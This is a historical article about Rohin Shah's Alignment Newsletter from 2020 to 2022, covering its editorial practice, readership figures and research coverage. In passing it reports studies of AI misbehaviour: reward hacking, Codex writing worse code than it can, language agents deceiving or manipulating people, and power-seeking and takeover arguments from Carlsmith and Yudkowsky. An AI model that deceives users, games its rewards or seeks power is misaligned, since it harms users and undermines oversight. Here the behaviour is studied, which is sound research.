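# The Alignment Newsletter after Rohin Shah joined DeepMind, 2020 to 2022

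## What the newsletter was when its editor moved to DeepMind

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research on AI alignment, which Rohin Shah edited from April 2018 until its last issue in July 2022. Shah started it as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and kept it going after he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in late 2020. It ran to 173 issues, each summarising a handful of recent papers, blog posts or podcasts, often with a signed comment underneath.

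AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment*, the abstract of a talk by a DeepMind researcher, adds that such systems should "not knowingly act against our interests". People working on alignment published in academic papers, on personal blogs, and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so keeping up took real effort. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah listed his own sources as other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sorting through new preprints, and complained that the last two were getting worse. One reader replied that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find new work at all.

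### From a seminar to a mailing list

The idea for the newsletter came up at a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that members take turns collecting new papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for this, so he volunteered to do it alone. He was writing summaries for his own files anyway, so he added a short one for each paper and a note on who should read it.

For a little under two months, the emails, five in all, went out only within CHAI. By the fourth, Shah couldn't summarise everything he came across, so he included some links without summaries. On 9 April 2018 he sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient. He then announced it, and the second issue had 141 subscribers.

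Shah had deliberately held the newsletter back. In the *One Year Retrospective*, he reasoned that people will try only so many new things, and that a newsletter that fizzled out would make them less willing to sign up for the next one. For the same reason, he privately committed to at least six months, provided that most other people still thought the newsletter was worth having.

### Inside an issue

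Issue 130 of the Alignment Newsletter (AN #130), from December 2020, shows the layout at the start of the DeepMind period. Because it is an end-of-year issue, podcasts and reviews of the field take up most of the space normally given to new papers. Each of its eight entries gives the title, the authors, the summariser's name and a summary, and four also have a paragraph headed "Rohin's opinion". Shah wrote all eight summaries himself, although CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) had reported eight active summarisers, with pay on offer, a little over a year earlier.

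The highlights come first. In AN #130 they are AXRP, a new podcast in which Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their papers; an annual review of the field by a writer called Larks, for people deciding which alignment organisations to give money to; and a database of AI safety papers. Shah comments that the Larks review shows every year how much work his newsletter leaves out.

A section on technical alignment follows, with subheadings by topic. Each topic here has one AXRP episode, and the summaries go well beyond saying what the episode is about. For example, in the episode on "negotiable reinforcement learning", Andrew Critch discusses how one AI system should act for several people who disagree about the facts. If they all hold the same beliefs, then by a theorem of John Harsanyi's, any reasonable way of combining their preferences amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.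 Critch's paper proves that when their beliefs differ, every Pareto optimal policy (one that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off) still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights shift over time towards the people whose beliefs turn out to fit reality better. Everyone agrees to this because everyone expects to be right, but the people who turn out to be wrong get less, and Shah calls this unfair in his summary.

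Another episode revisits an experiment in which Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a simulated goalkeeper that flailed seemingly at random, making the opposing kicker miss the ball entirely. According to the summary, policy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so a single scale of competence doesn't work for ranking such systems.

The split between summary and opinion is easiest to see in the third episode, where Filan interviewed Shah himself about a paper on learning human biases. Shah wanted AI systems that try to help their users, partly by asking questions and partly by working out from people's behaviour what they care about. Filan preferred to give a superintelligent system a well-defined task, such as building a thriving city. He had three reasons:

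- Researchers can tell more easily whether they are succeeding at a defined task.
- They can make the tasks harder as the systems improve, whereas "make my life better" is hard from the outset.
- It is easier to judge whether a city is good than whether a life has got better.

The summary sets all this out, including Shah's objection to the third reason, which is that people can already tell a good personal assistant from a bad one. He makes concessions only in the opinion, where he broadly accepts Filan's first two points and admits that he had been "somewhat talking past him". He explains that he wants specialised systems, such as a financial adviser, built with general techniques for making a system try to be helpful. The separation between summary and opinion isn't perfectly clean, since Shah was summarising a conversation he had taken part in. He had noticed that problem in 2019, when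 he worried that his own posts got no fresh perspective in the newsletter and could think of no easy fix.

In AN #130, the technical part is followed by one entry on AI governance. In it, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, explains why it is hard to know what to fund. Stricter safety rules in the United States and Europe, for example, might do harm by moving AI development to countries with lower standards. Open Philanthropy had therefore kept to aims that looked neutral at worst, such as research into which aims are good. The issue ends with a news item about an online workshop on software verification.

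Many issues also had a section called "Other progress in AI", for machine learning research outside alignment. AN #125 has one, with an entry on reinforcement learning, but AN #130 does not. One reader commented on AN #125 that these papers usually interested them most, because they were the least likely to find them on their own.

Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that authors write about ideas they already believe in, so a researcher who had no part in the work can give a better sense of how much it matters. But he kept strong criticism out of the public version, mainly because when a paper left him with a bad impression, he put the chance at about 90% that talking to its authors would improve that impression. He also didn't want to alienate people, or to have most of the field pick up a belief just because it had appeared in his newsletter.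 He put the harsher comments in a private edition for CHAI.

### Email, forums, audio and a spreadsheet

Shah distributed the newsletter mainly by email. He at first aimed to send each issue on a Monday and later moved to Wednesdays, a change he announced in a bonus issue on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He also posted the issues on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the index page, Shah (2018), *Alignment Newsletter*, links to an RSS feed. The forum posts drew little discussion. In 2019 he was getting a comment on the content about once every three or four weeks, and he didn't know why there were so few.

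Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded an audio version, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast. He read out the whole text, and an episode could be quite long. The one for AN #163 runs nineteen and a half minutes, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. In the newsletter's first year, Xiaohu Zhu had offered to translate it into Mandarin.

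The newsletter also had a summary database, a public spreadsheet of everything it had ever summarised. Shah claimed, only half joking, that the database was the real product and the weekly email was its changelog. He was right in a mechanical sense, because a script of his generated each email from the spreadsheet. The script also checked for mistakes and stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary.

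Shah suggested two main uses for the database. Someone starting a literature review could go to the relevant category and use the summaries to decide what to read in full. Someone who had just come across a paper could search for its title to see whether a summary already existed. Shah did this himself a couple of times a week, often to find out what he had once thought of something. The database had gaps, at least in 2019. It had little from before 2018, and it was thin on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is, because Shah found much of that work hard to understand.

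### When Shah changed jobs

No source gives Shah's first day at DeepMind, but the newsletter narrows it down. AN #125 is the earliest issue known to carry a notice that he works there and that the newsletter "represents my personal views and not those of my employer". AN #124 appears to go straight from its standard introduction to the first summary, without the notice. AN #129 and AN #130 also carry it.

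AN #125 came out no earlier than 28 October 2020, when the paper in its first highlight, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), went online. AN #145 went up on 9 April 2021. Counting back twenty weekly issues from then gives about 20 November for AN #125, and any skipped week would make it earlier. The notice was therefore in place by about 20 November, unless some week brought two issues. Shah may have started the job a little before he added the notice.

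CHAI's own pages fit this. CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, his profile there, has him as a PhD student from 2014 to 2020. The centre also announced, in CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*, that he had published his thesis and was now a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

The notice mattered because any praise for a DeepMind paper now came from a DeepMind employee, and Shah evidently wanted readers to take it as his own opinion. He remained the newsletter's "editor and main contributor", as the podcast TalkRL billed him after the move. He also stayed at the company, and the interviewer Robert Wiblin later introduced him as head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

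### Who was reading

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019, which puzzled Shah. He estimated that only 100 to 200 of them would be people working on AI safety and strategy, even if most people in the field had signed up. So he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. The sample included six researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), four members of the community concerned with that risk, three students, and five people he couldn't find. For nearly everyone he didn't already know, he couldn't tell why they had subscribed.

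Two years later, a few months after joining DeepMind, he published a second set of figures. The last row of the table comes from multiplying figures in the rows above it.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

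The open rate fell, but the list had grown so much that the number of people opening an issue roughly doubled. The list nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, but the number of people who followed a link stayed about the same.

Shah wasn't too worried about the open rate or the click rate. Interests change, he wrote, and many people stop opening a newsletter without unsubscribing. He had also done nothing to publicise his, and he guessed that publicity keeps open rates up elsewhere by bringing in new subscribers, who are probably keener. He thought clicks had fallen because his summaries now explained more, so readers had less need of the original paper, and because each issue had fewer items that might interest them. That seems plausible, and if so, the low click rate partly reflects how well the summaries explained the papers. But readers who have lost interest don't click either, so the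 click rate alone can't confirm this. He couldn't explain why the open rate jumped back and forth between under 20% and over 40% early in the pandemic, without ever landing in between.

These numbers cover email only and leave out anyone who read the forum posts or listened to Miles. Growth was slower after April 2021. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Alignment Newsletter* puts the list at over 2,600 subscribers as of May 2022. The entry's editors first gave that figure for December 2021, then updated the date twice but not the number.

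## Fewer contributors and a more selective newsletter

In September 2019, about a year before Shah moved to DeepMind, CHAI reported that the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all with the option of being paid, and a formal application process. Georg Arndt had become publisher, compiling finished summaries into an issue and sending it out. Five months earlier, in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah had counted only two writers besides himself.

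Shah recruited the team because he was falling behind. In his August 2019 *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019), he said that issues were coming out only every other week and that he had a backlog of more than 100 articles. Other work seemed more important to him by then, and he was getting less out of reading papers. He wanted people who were likely to write at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month. Someone with deep expertise in a neglected topic, such as formal verification, could instead commit to covering it for six months.

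Shah also had an editorial reason for wanting more writers. He wrote that he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and had got worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He expected that more writers would make the newsletter "better reflect a diversity of opinions".

By April 2021, a few months after Shah started at DeepMind, the newsletter had nine other contributors in theory. Over half had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote them only occasionally, so Shah was writing most of the newsletter himself. Arndt still helped with publishing, along with Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups.

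Shah didn't think the scheme had failed. It had got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule and saved him time, and most of the recruits wrote a fair number of good summaries before drifting away. To keep the scheme going, he would have had to recruit again every so often, and he chose not to because he now wanted a different kind of newsletter. He would still take on anyone who promised about 20 summaries.

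The newsletter relied less on contributors after Shah joined DeepMind, and the credits in its issues support this. The table counts these credits in eleven issues, excluding news items.

| Period | Issues | Summaries | By contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | #105, #109, #110, #113 | 34 | 8 |
| December 2020 | #130 | 7 | 0 |
| Spring 2021 | #148 (first five summaries), #149 | 10 | 0 |
| August to December 2021 | #162, #168, #169, #170 | 22 | 4 |

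Before the move, contributors wrote nearly a quarter of the summaries, two in every issue. Afterwards they wrote four out of 39. All four are in AN #169 and AN #170, where contributors had a larger share than in the summer of 2020, so their contributions had become occasional rather than regular. This is a small sample, but later evidence is consistent with it. Shah wrote everything in AN #171, #172 and #173, and in May 2022 the editors of the EA Forum entry on the newsletter still credited him with "most of the content".

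AN #105 opened with a contributor's summary, written by Nicholas, on the long-run growth of the world economy, but Shah wrote all the highlights in the later issues counted here.

AN #170 is an example of what a second writer added. Robert summarised a paper on why language models go astray after an early mistake, and Zach summarised one on reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the measure it was trained on but fails at what its designers wanted. The paper Zach summarised tested nine flawed measures and found reward hacking with five of them. In four cases it increased abruptly as the systems got more capable. Zach thought the measures were so obviously wrong that the bad behaviour wasn't very surprising. Shah added a comment underneath. The researchers had explained that one of the measures, average speed in a driving simulation, was the default setting, and that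 they noticed the problem only after training large networks on it.

### Advertisements and explanations

In April 2021 Shah divided his summaries into two kinds. Advertisements state the problem and the results, so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. Explanations also give the key insight behind the results, spell out the jargon and add examples, so that readers can skip the paper. He believed he had moved towards explanations over time, and that this had made his summaries longer.

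AN #109 has a clear advertisement for a discussion of how a human judge should pick the winner of a debate between two AI systems. Shah explains the question in two sentences and says in a third that the discussion goes into it in some depth.

The first item in AN #148 is a good example of an explanation. It covers a paper by Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal about the mistakes that image classifiers make. Shah takes a dataset with ten equally common classes and supposes that 30% of the airplanes are labeled "car", so that 3% of all the labels are wrong. A network then trains until it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. On new images with the same kind of errors, it would match the labels most often by classifying every airplane as an airplane, and would then disagree with them 3% of the time. In practice it classifies about 30% of the new airplanes as cars. These are not the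 same set as the mislabeled airplanes, so it disagrees with the labels more often, 4.2% of the time (10% × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The network has learned the pattern of the errors as well as the classes. Shah's summary is long enough that he ends it with a "summary of the summary". He sent it to Nakkiran and Bansal, and Nakkiran replied that he agreed with everything in it.

Sometimes a single explanation filled a whole issue. AN #163, which MyPodcastData reproduces in full, covers only finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical theory for working out what causes what. Shah introduces it with a menu of six items: chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. Each item can be classified by type (drink, dessert or savoury) and by temperature (hot or cold). Each combination picks out exactly one item (a hot dessert has to be the lava cake), so the two classifications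 "factor" the menu. First letter and number of words would also work, but first letter and temperature wouldn't, because the lasagna and the lava cake both start with "L" and are both hot.

The purpose of the theory is to infer causes from statistics. Shah's later example has three bits, any two of which determine the third. Two of them came from separate tosses of a biased coin, and the third was computed from those. If only one pair of bits is statistically independent, the theory implies, without any need for an experiment, that this pair came first and the remaining bit was derived from it.

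Shah labelled the issue a combined summary and opinion, and warned that Garrabrant might not agree with his interpretation. He also admitted that he had no good intuition for why the main theorem holds, though he could follow each step of the proof.

He wrote AN #163 a few months after learning that whole-issue summaries were the least popular part of the newsletter. In a spring 2021 survey with 66 responses, readers rated its parts from 1 ("useless") to 5 ("this is amazing").

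| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Long summaries (a full issue on one topic) | 3.88 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |

The low score surprised Shah, since readers had told him unprompted that they liked the long summaries. He said he would probably write fewer of them. When one reader protested, he said he would still write one for a major report but might write something shorter on a more specialised theory. The differences in ratings are small, and people working in the field were more likely to respond than ordinary readers. Still, readers rated the regular summaries higher than the opinions, which doesn't fit well with Shah's view in 2019 that the opinions were probably the key feature.

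### Choosing by his own views

In 2019 Shah worried about having too much to summarise. Two years later the field was producing more and his summaries were longer, but he was keeping up. He wrote that this was because he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and so left more out. The issues counted above fit this. The four from summer 2020 have seven to ten summaries each, while AN #149, #162, #168, #169 and #170 have four to six.

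He attributed the change to his views having settled. At the time of the 2019 retrospective, he had been working on AI safety for a year and a half, everything still felt confusing, and his opinions swung every couple of months. By 2021 he had "a relatively firm framework" and was filling in details. He looked back at a conversation he had recorded in August 2019 and found that he still agreed with what he had said. He doubted that he would have still agreed with a conversation from August 2018 even one year later.

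He said openly that, as a result, he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. Other researchers would probably have picked a quite different set, especially from the academic literature. In 2019 he had hoped for nearly the opposite, and wanted more writers because his own beliefs were limiting what he could do. Once most of the contributors had gone, he accepted that limit and called it a newsletter about his views.

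Shah acknowledged that anyone who wanted an overview of the field would get a worse one than before, although he thought it was still pretty good. The survey suggests that this mattered to his readers. By far the most common benefit they described was keeping up to date, especially with work that didn't appear on the Alignment Forum. One or two asked him to add plain links to papers he didn't have time to cover. He had done that in the early days but stopped because hardly anyone seemed to click on them.

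Shah also warned readers not to treat his choices as a verdict on people's work, even if they trusted his judgment completely. He said he was often wrong, by his own standards, about how important a piece of work was.

He also considered whether other researchers would benefit from hearing about an idea, which is different from judging how important the work is. Steady progress on training systems from human feedback, for instance, might matter a great deal to the world without being news to most people in alignment.

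### The editorial policy in AN #149

A couple of survey respondents suggested that Shah explain his editorial policy, since it had drifted over the years. He responded in May 2021 by making the policy the highlight of AN #149. He presented it as his current practice and made no promise to stick to it.

To get a summary, an article had to contain something conceptually new to the newsletter, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering. A replication usually didn't qualify unless Shah had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way the knowledge could help an alignment researcher. At first only a few subfields seemed relevant, especially reward learning (inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback), and he tried to cover most of the good work in them. Later he became interested in so many subfields that he couldn't keep up, so he chose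 largely by quick intuition and left out many good, relevant papers. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment.

To choose highlights, Shah asked whether most technical alignment researchers would find an article useful to read. A paper with practical tips for learning from human feedback could be excellent and still not be highlighted, because many researchers don't build such systems. He noted that stating his policy probably wouldn't have much impact, but that readers should know what to expect from the newsletter.

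Shah then explained that an entry's summary contained things the authors would agree with, while its opinion contained things he believed, whether or not the authors did. He often let authors comment on both before publication, and they were usually happy apart from small corrections.

The policy on errors complicates this division. Shah usually left out of a summary any claim he thought was wrong. If the claim was central to the article, he kept it and normally explained his disagreement in the opinion, though he might not if he had made the objection in an earlier issue or if it would take too long to explain. The summaries were fair to authors, but they were not a neutral record of the articles, and a reader could not tell from a summary what Shah had dropped. Showing drafts to authors would catch a misrepresentation, but an author may not object to the omission of a weak claim.

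### Carlsmith's six claims in AN #170

The highlights of AN #170 show the policy applied to a subject on which Shah had firm views of his own. The main one is a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the core argument that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. His argument has six claims, all about the period up to 2070:

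1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, on the scale of trillions of dollars.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe.

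Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith can therefore multiply the six probabilities together. In the version Shah summarised, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith gives the fifth claim 40%, reasoning that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the complete disempowerment of humanity. Multiplying all six probabilities gave him about 5%. He regarded this as a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that break one of his assumptions, and he would have added a couple of percentage points for that.

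Much of Shah's summary is about why the obvious remedies might fail. Developers could keep AI systems specialised, but the incentives to make them general are strong, and some specialised systems are dangerous too. They could insist on a high standard of safety before release, but a system might seek power during training, and competition pushes companies to release early. They could correct a system after it misbehaves, but this works only while people have power at least comparable to the system's.

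Shah gives his own estimate only in the opinion. He filled in the six probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided he had set the fourth too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in having more faith in the remedies, though he called the gap tiny compared with how uncertain they both were. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a later summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year after writing it.

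The second highlight is a critical response to Carlsmith by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. Soares expected advanced AI sooner than Carlsmith did and doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. He didn't expect a trillion-dollar accident to serve as a warning, because he thought there was too narrow a range of capability in which an AI system could cause such an accident but not a catastrophe.

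He also objected to the method because he thought that splitting an argument into six claims that must all be true tends to make the final probability too low. If he was right, the objection applies to Shah's 4% as much as to Carlsmith's 5%, since Shah used the same six claims. Shah summarized the response without adding an opinion.

### Shah and Yudkowsky in AN #171

The first highlight in AN #171 is a debate between Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a pessimist Shah disagreed with much more strongly. Choosing articles by fit with his views therefore didn't mean leaving out pessimists.

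In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky argues that AI will keep improving until it either destroys the world or helps someone perform a "pivotal act" that stops careless developers from destroying it. Either outcome requires plans with enormous effects on the world, and these require what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist reasoning, which means forecasting what will happen, spotting obstacles and finding ways round them. Developers select AI systems for impressive results, which eventually produces this reasoning but doesn't determine its goals. Since survival and power are useful for almost any goal, Yudkowsky concludes that extinction is the default outcome.

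Ngo suggests several possible solutions, such as using less dangerous AI to do alignment research or building systems that only describe plans and never carry them out. Yudkowsky replies that an AI good enough to make a real difference to alignment research is almost certainly dangerous already. He thinks the danger of systems that only describe plans lies in the plans themselves, because people could carry out one they don't understand.

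Shah opens his opinion by declaring "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that people will end up building systems capable of it. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, which he put down to three disagreements:

- **Partial solutions can buy time.** Many approaches don't solve the problem but do raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. If a system only describes plans, a deadly plan has to be complicated enough to fool the people carrying it out. Shah thought there was a real chance that such measures would hold until AI was capable of a pivotal act.
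- **The goal may turn out well enough.** Consequentialist reasoning is dangerous only when it serves a bad goal. Shah saw a real chance that it would serve an acceptable one even without much work on alignment.
- **People will show some restraint.** He expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest things.

Shah wished more of the debate had been about whether safe AI could do better alignment research, because he thought much of the disagreement depended on that question. He expected AI systems to work by rules of thumb that gradually become less shallow, until they add up to the kind of planning Yudkowsky describes. If so, fairly safe systems could be useful for a good while before that point. He suspected that Yudkowsky expected a sharper break between shallow rules of thumb and that kind of planning.

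The other highlight in AN #171 covers a debate on the same question, whether AI progress will come in jumps, between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he left out the back-and-forth and listed the ideas behind each view separately. One idea supporting jumps is that a machine with 19 of its 20 parts may do nothing until the last one is added. The list for smooth progress includes the idea that a measure tends to rise steadily when many people are working hard to improve it. Shah wrote that the two lists seemed quite compatible and that he believed everything on them to some degree. He added that there were presumably other claims, not yet stated, on which Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree.

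## The growing place of language models

The debates in AN #170 and AN #171 were about AI systems that nobody had built yet, but in the DeepMind period Shah also gave more space to systems already in use, especially large language models. These neural networks learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The best known at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

The issue titles, all listed on Shah's LessWrong index page, give a rough measure of the change. AN #86 to #129 and AN #130 to #173 form two sets of 44 issues, divided in December 2020. The count below includes titles that mention language models, GPT, large or pretrained models, or scaling (making neural networks bigger and giving them more data and computation).

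| | AN #86–#129 | AN #130–#173 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles that mention the subject | 4 (#87, #102, #113, #125) | 10 (#136, #137, #140, #141, #144, #156, #162, #164, #165, #173) |
| Titles about it in other words | 0 | 2 (#152, #157) |
| Total | 4 | 12 |

The share of titles about language models tripled, from 9% to 27%. Whether to count the two titles in the middle row is a judgement call. The title of *Newsletter #152* mentions "few-shot learning", which is learning a task from a handful of examples, but the issue's highlight is a paper about GPT-3. The other title mentions Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on a language model. On wording alone, the count is 4 against 10, or 5 against 10 if AN #103 is included, because its title is partly about combining natural language with reinforcement learning.

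A title usually reflects only one item in an issue. For instance, AN #170 has a title about power-seeking AI but also includes Robert's summary on how language models go astray. The rise wasn't steady. Eleven of the twelve later titles about language models fall between AN #136 and AN #165, and none of the next seven issues has one.

The field itself was changing, and the newsletter had covered GPT-3 in AN #102, months before Shah changed jobs. Shah (2021) also wrote in *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* that he had become more selective, so it is unclear from article titles whether the shift reflects his taste or the field's. His new employer is a less likely explanation, since none of the lead articles in the four issues described next came from DeepMind.

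### Four issues from 2021

AN #141 leads with a proposal by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. One argument against working on AI safety was that researchers couldn't test whether their ideas worked. In response, Cotra proposed practising on "narrowly superhuman" models, which contain more knowledge of some subject than the people who use or supervise them have. GPT-3's training text presumably gave it more medical knowledge than most laypeople have, but it wouldn't necessarily give its best answer to someone asking about their health. Researchers would try to get it to give that answer. Making the model bigger doesn't count, because that adds ability without improving alignment, and companies would do it anyway.

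Cotra expected this work to build practical skills and to deal with some problems early, so that researchers would have time for new ones later. Shah was "very sympathetic" but still thought his own conceptual work was more important. He said he wouldn't be surprised to take on such a project within two years, and he was already working on a benchmark to encourage research of this kind.

The title of AN #144 refers to a paper by Kevin Lu and colleagues. They retrained about 0.1% of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) of GPT-2, an earlier language model, for tasks unrelated to language, such as classifying images. It did about as well as similar networks trained on those tasks from scratch. Shah called this "a pretty cool result" and said he didn't know what he would have predicted.

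*Alignment of Language Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, appears later in the issue and covers the familiar alignment problems for a system that acts only by producing language. Such a system should be less able to hurt anyone physically, but it could deceive or manipulate people. Their definition of deception doesn't require intent. A system deceives someone if it sends a signal, or suggestively withholds one, that leads the person to believe something false that benefits the system. Manipulation is similar, except that the person takes an action they in some sense shouldn't have taken. Kenton and colleagues wanted to cover bad means of influence as well as bad results, so they didn't define this simply as an action that harms the person. Shah summarised the paper without giving an opinion, though he commented on three other items in the issue.

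AN #157 includes an experiment on misalignment. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a precursor of the model behind Copilot, on 164 hand-written Python problems. The largest version, with extra training on similar problems, solved 29% on its first try. When it had 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 78% of the problems.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also looked for cases where Codex could do what the user wanted and could tell what that was, but did something else. It found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the programmer's existing code contained subtle mistakes. Codex had learned to continue code in the most likely way, and in its training data buggy code tends to lead to more buggy code. The gap between its performance with and without mistakes in the existing code widened as the models got bigger.

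Shah "really liked" the experiment. He thought it captured what he expected of dangerous AI systems, which would "know" how to do what people want but not be "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that this language attributed goals to a system that was only predicting text, as its developers had trained it to. Shah replied, "I care whether it solves my problem", and pointed out that systems that exploit a badly written reward are also doing what their training rewarded. The reader came to call the behaviour misalignment, but still thought a system without motives might have an advantage, because people could redirect it by changing the prompt.

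AN #165 covered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite false answers, written by Stephanie Lin and colleagues. Larger models were less truthful than smaller ones on these questions, although they did better on ordinary trivia. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences follow, GPT-3 replied with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's novels. The answer is false, but it is a sensible prediction of the text that would come next, since the question mostly makes sense in the context of those novels. The best result, 58%, came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, while people scored 94%.

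Shah guessed that better prompts might reverse the trend of larger models being less truthful. If told that the questions were about the real world, a capable enough model might infer that Asimov was irrelevant. Truthfulness would then fall with model size up to some point and rise after that. Lin and colleagues had tried the helpful prompt only on their largest model, so their results couldn't show whether he was right.

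The same issue includes some evidence that a model's size can change how it responds to instructions. Jason Wei and colleagues trained models to follow written instructions, then tested them on new kinds of tasks. The training lowered the scores of models with up to 8 billion parameters but raised those of models with 68 and 137 billion parameters by about 15 percentage points. Shah had no explanation for the pattern but thought it was worth investigating.

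Codex's bugs and GPT-3's Three Laws were fairly harmless examples of misaligned behaviour. Worse ones followed. In *Import AI 404*, Clark (2025) reported that three safety researchers had updated a 2022 paper on alignment with recent examples of AI systems "going rogue".

### What Shah kept covering

Of the 44 later titles, 32 are about something other than language models. Agent foundations appears in AN #143 and in AN #163, the issue on finite factored sets. AN #141 recommends an introduction to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of how to learn from data. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, appears throughout the period. AN #159 covers agents that trained on automatically generated games, and the final issue has an entry on agents that learn by following an expert.

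AN #141 continued the newsletter's coverage of forecasting with a summary of Guilhermo Costa's comparison of bees and machine learning models. Both had to classify images after seeing only a few examples, and the models matched the bees with about 1,000 times less computation. Cotra's "biological anchors" method uses the computation in animal brains to estimate how much transformative AI would need. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Using Costa's figure and changing nothing else moves the method's median date for such AI from 2050 to 2035, though Costa advised moving it only to about 2045. Shah thought the comparison had favoured the models. His own "wild" guess was 20 times less computation, which also gave him a date of about 2045.

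Even issues with a language model in the title covered other subjects. AN #162 highlights a report of over 150 pages by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on "foundation models", large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. If everyone builds on the same few models, a flaw in one spreads to everything built on it. The issue also covers Evan Hubinger's proposal for a game in which one side plants a flaw in a model and the other has to find it. Shah liked the game as a benchmark but thought that automating the search against a human opponent was not yet feasible.

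A governance entry in the same issue covers a post by Jasmine Wang that draws lessons for AI from a dispute over whether to publish bird flu research. Wang suggests that AI researchers set up their own review body instead of depending on a state-led one. Shah disagreed because he expected most of the risk to come from companies, and he thought a researcher-run body would be much worse than a state-led one at binding them.

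### Gopher and Chinchilla

Language models take up most of AN #173, the last issue. Its first highlight is Gopher, a family of models by Jack Rae and colleagues at DeepMind. The largest had 280 billion parameters and beat the previous best results on 100 of 124 tests. Shah found it most interesting that every model had trained on the same amount of text, so any difference between them came from size. Size helped a lot in subjects such as medicine and the humanities, but made little difference or even hurt performance in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense.

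Gopher also did better on TruthfulQA as it got larger. Shah called this surprising, since the benchmark's designers had expected the opposite. He had thought this reversal possible in AN #165, but he doesn't connect it to prompts in his summary, so the summary doesn't confirm his earlier explanation.

A result on toxic language fits that explanation better. Given a toxic message, larger Gopher models wrote replies that were more toxic than those of smaller models. When a prompt told the model to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive", the replies got slightly less toxic with size. Rae and colleagues speculated that larger models were better both at imitating the user's tone and at taking the prompt into account.

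The second highlight is Chinchilla, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training data. If *C* is the computation, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data, Shah assumes that the best choices follow two formulas, in which *k* and *k′* are constants:

*N* = *k*·*C*^*a* and *D* = *k′*·*C*^*b*

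Training computation, *C*, is proportional to *N* × *D*, because every parameter takes part in processing every piece of data. Multiplying the formulas for *N* and *D* gives a product proportional to *C*^(*a*+*b*). Since that product must also be proportional to *C*, *a* + *b* = 1, and only the value of *a* remains to be determined.

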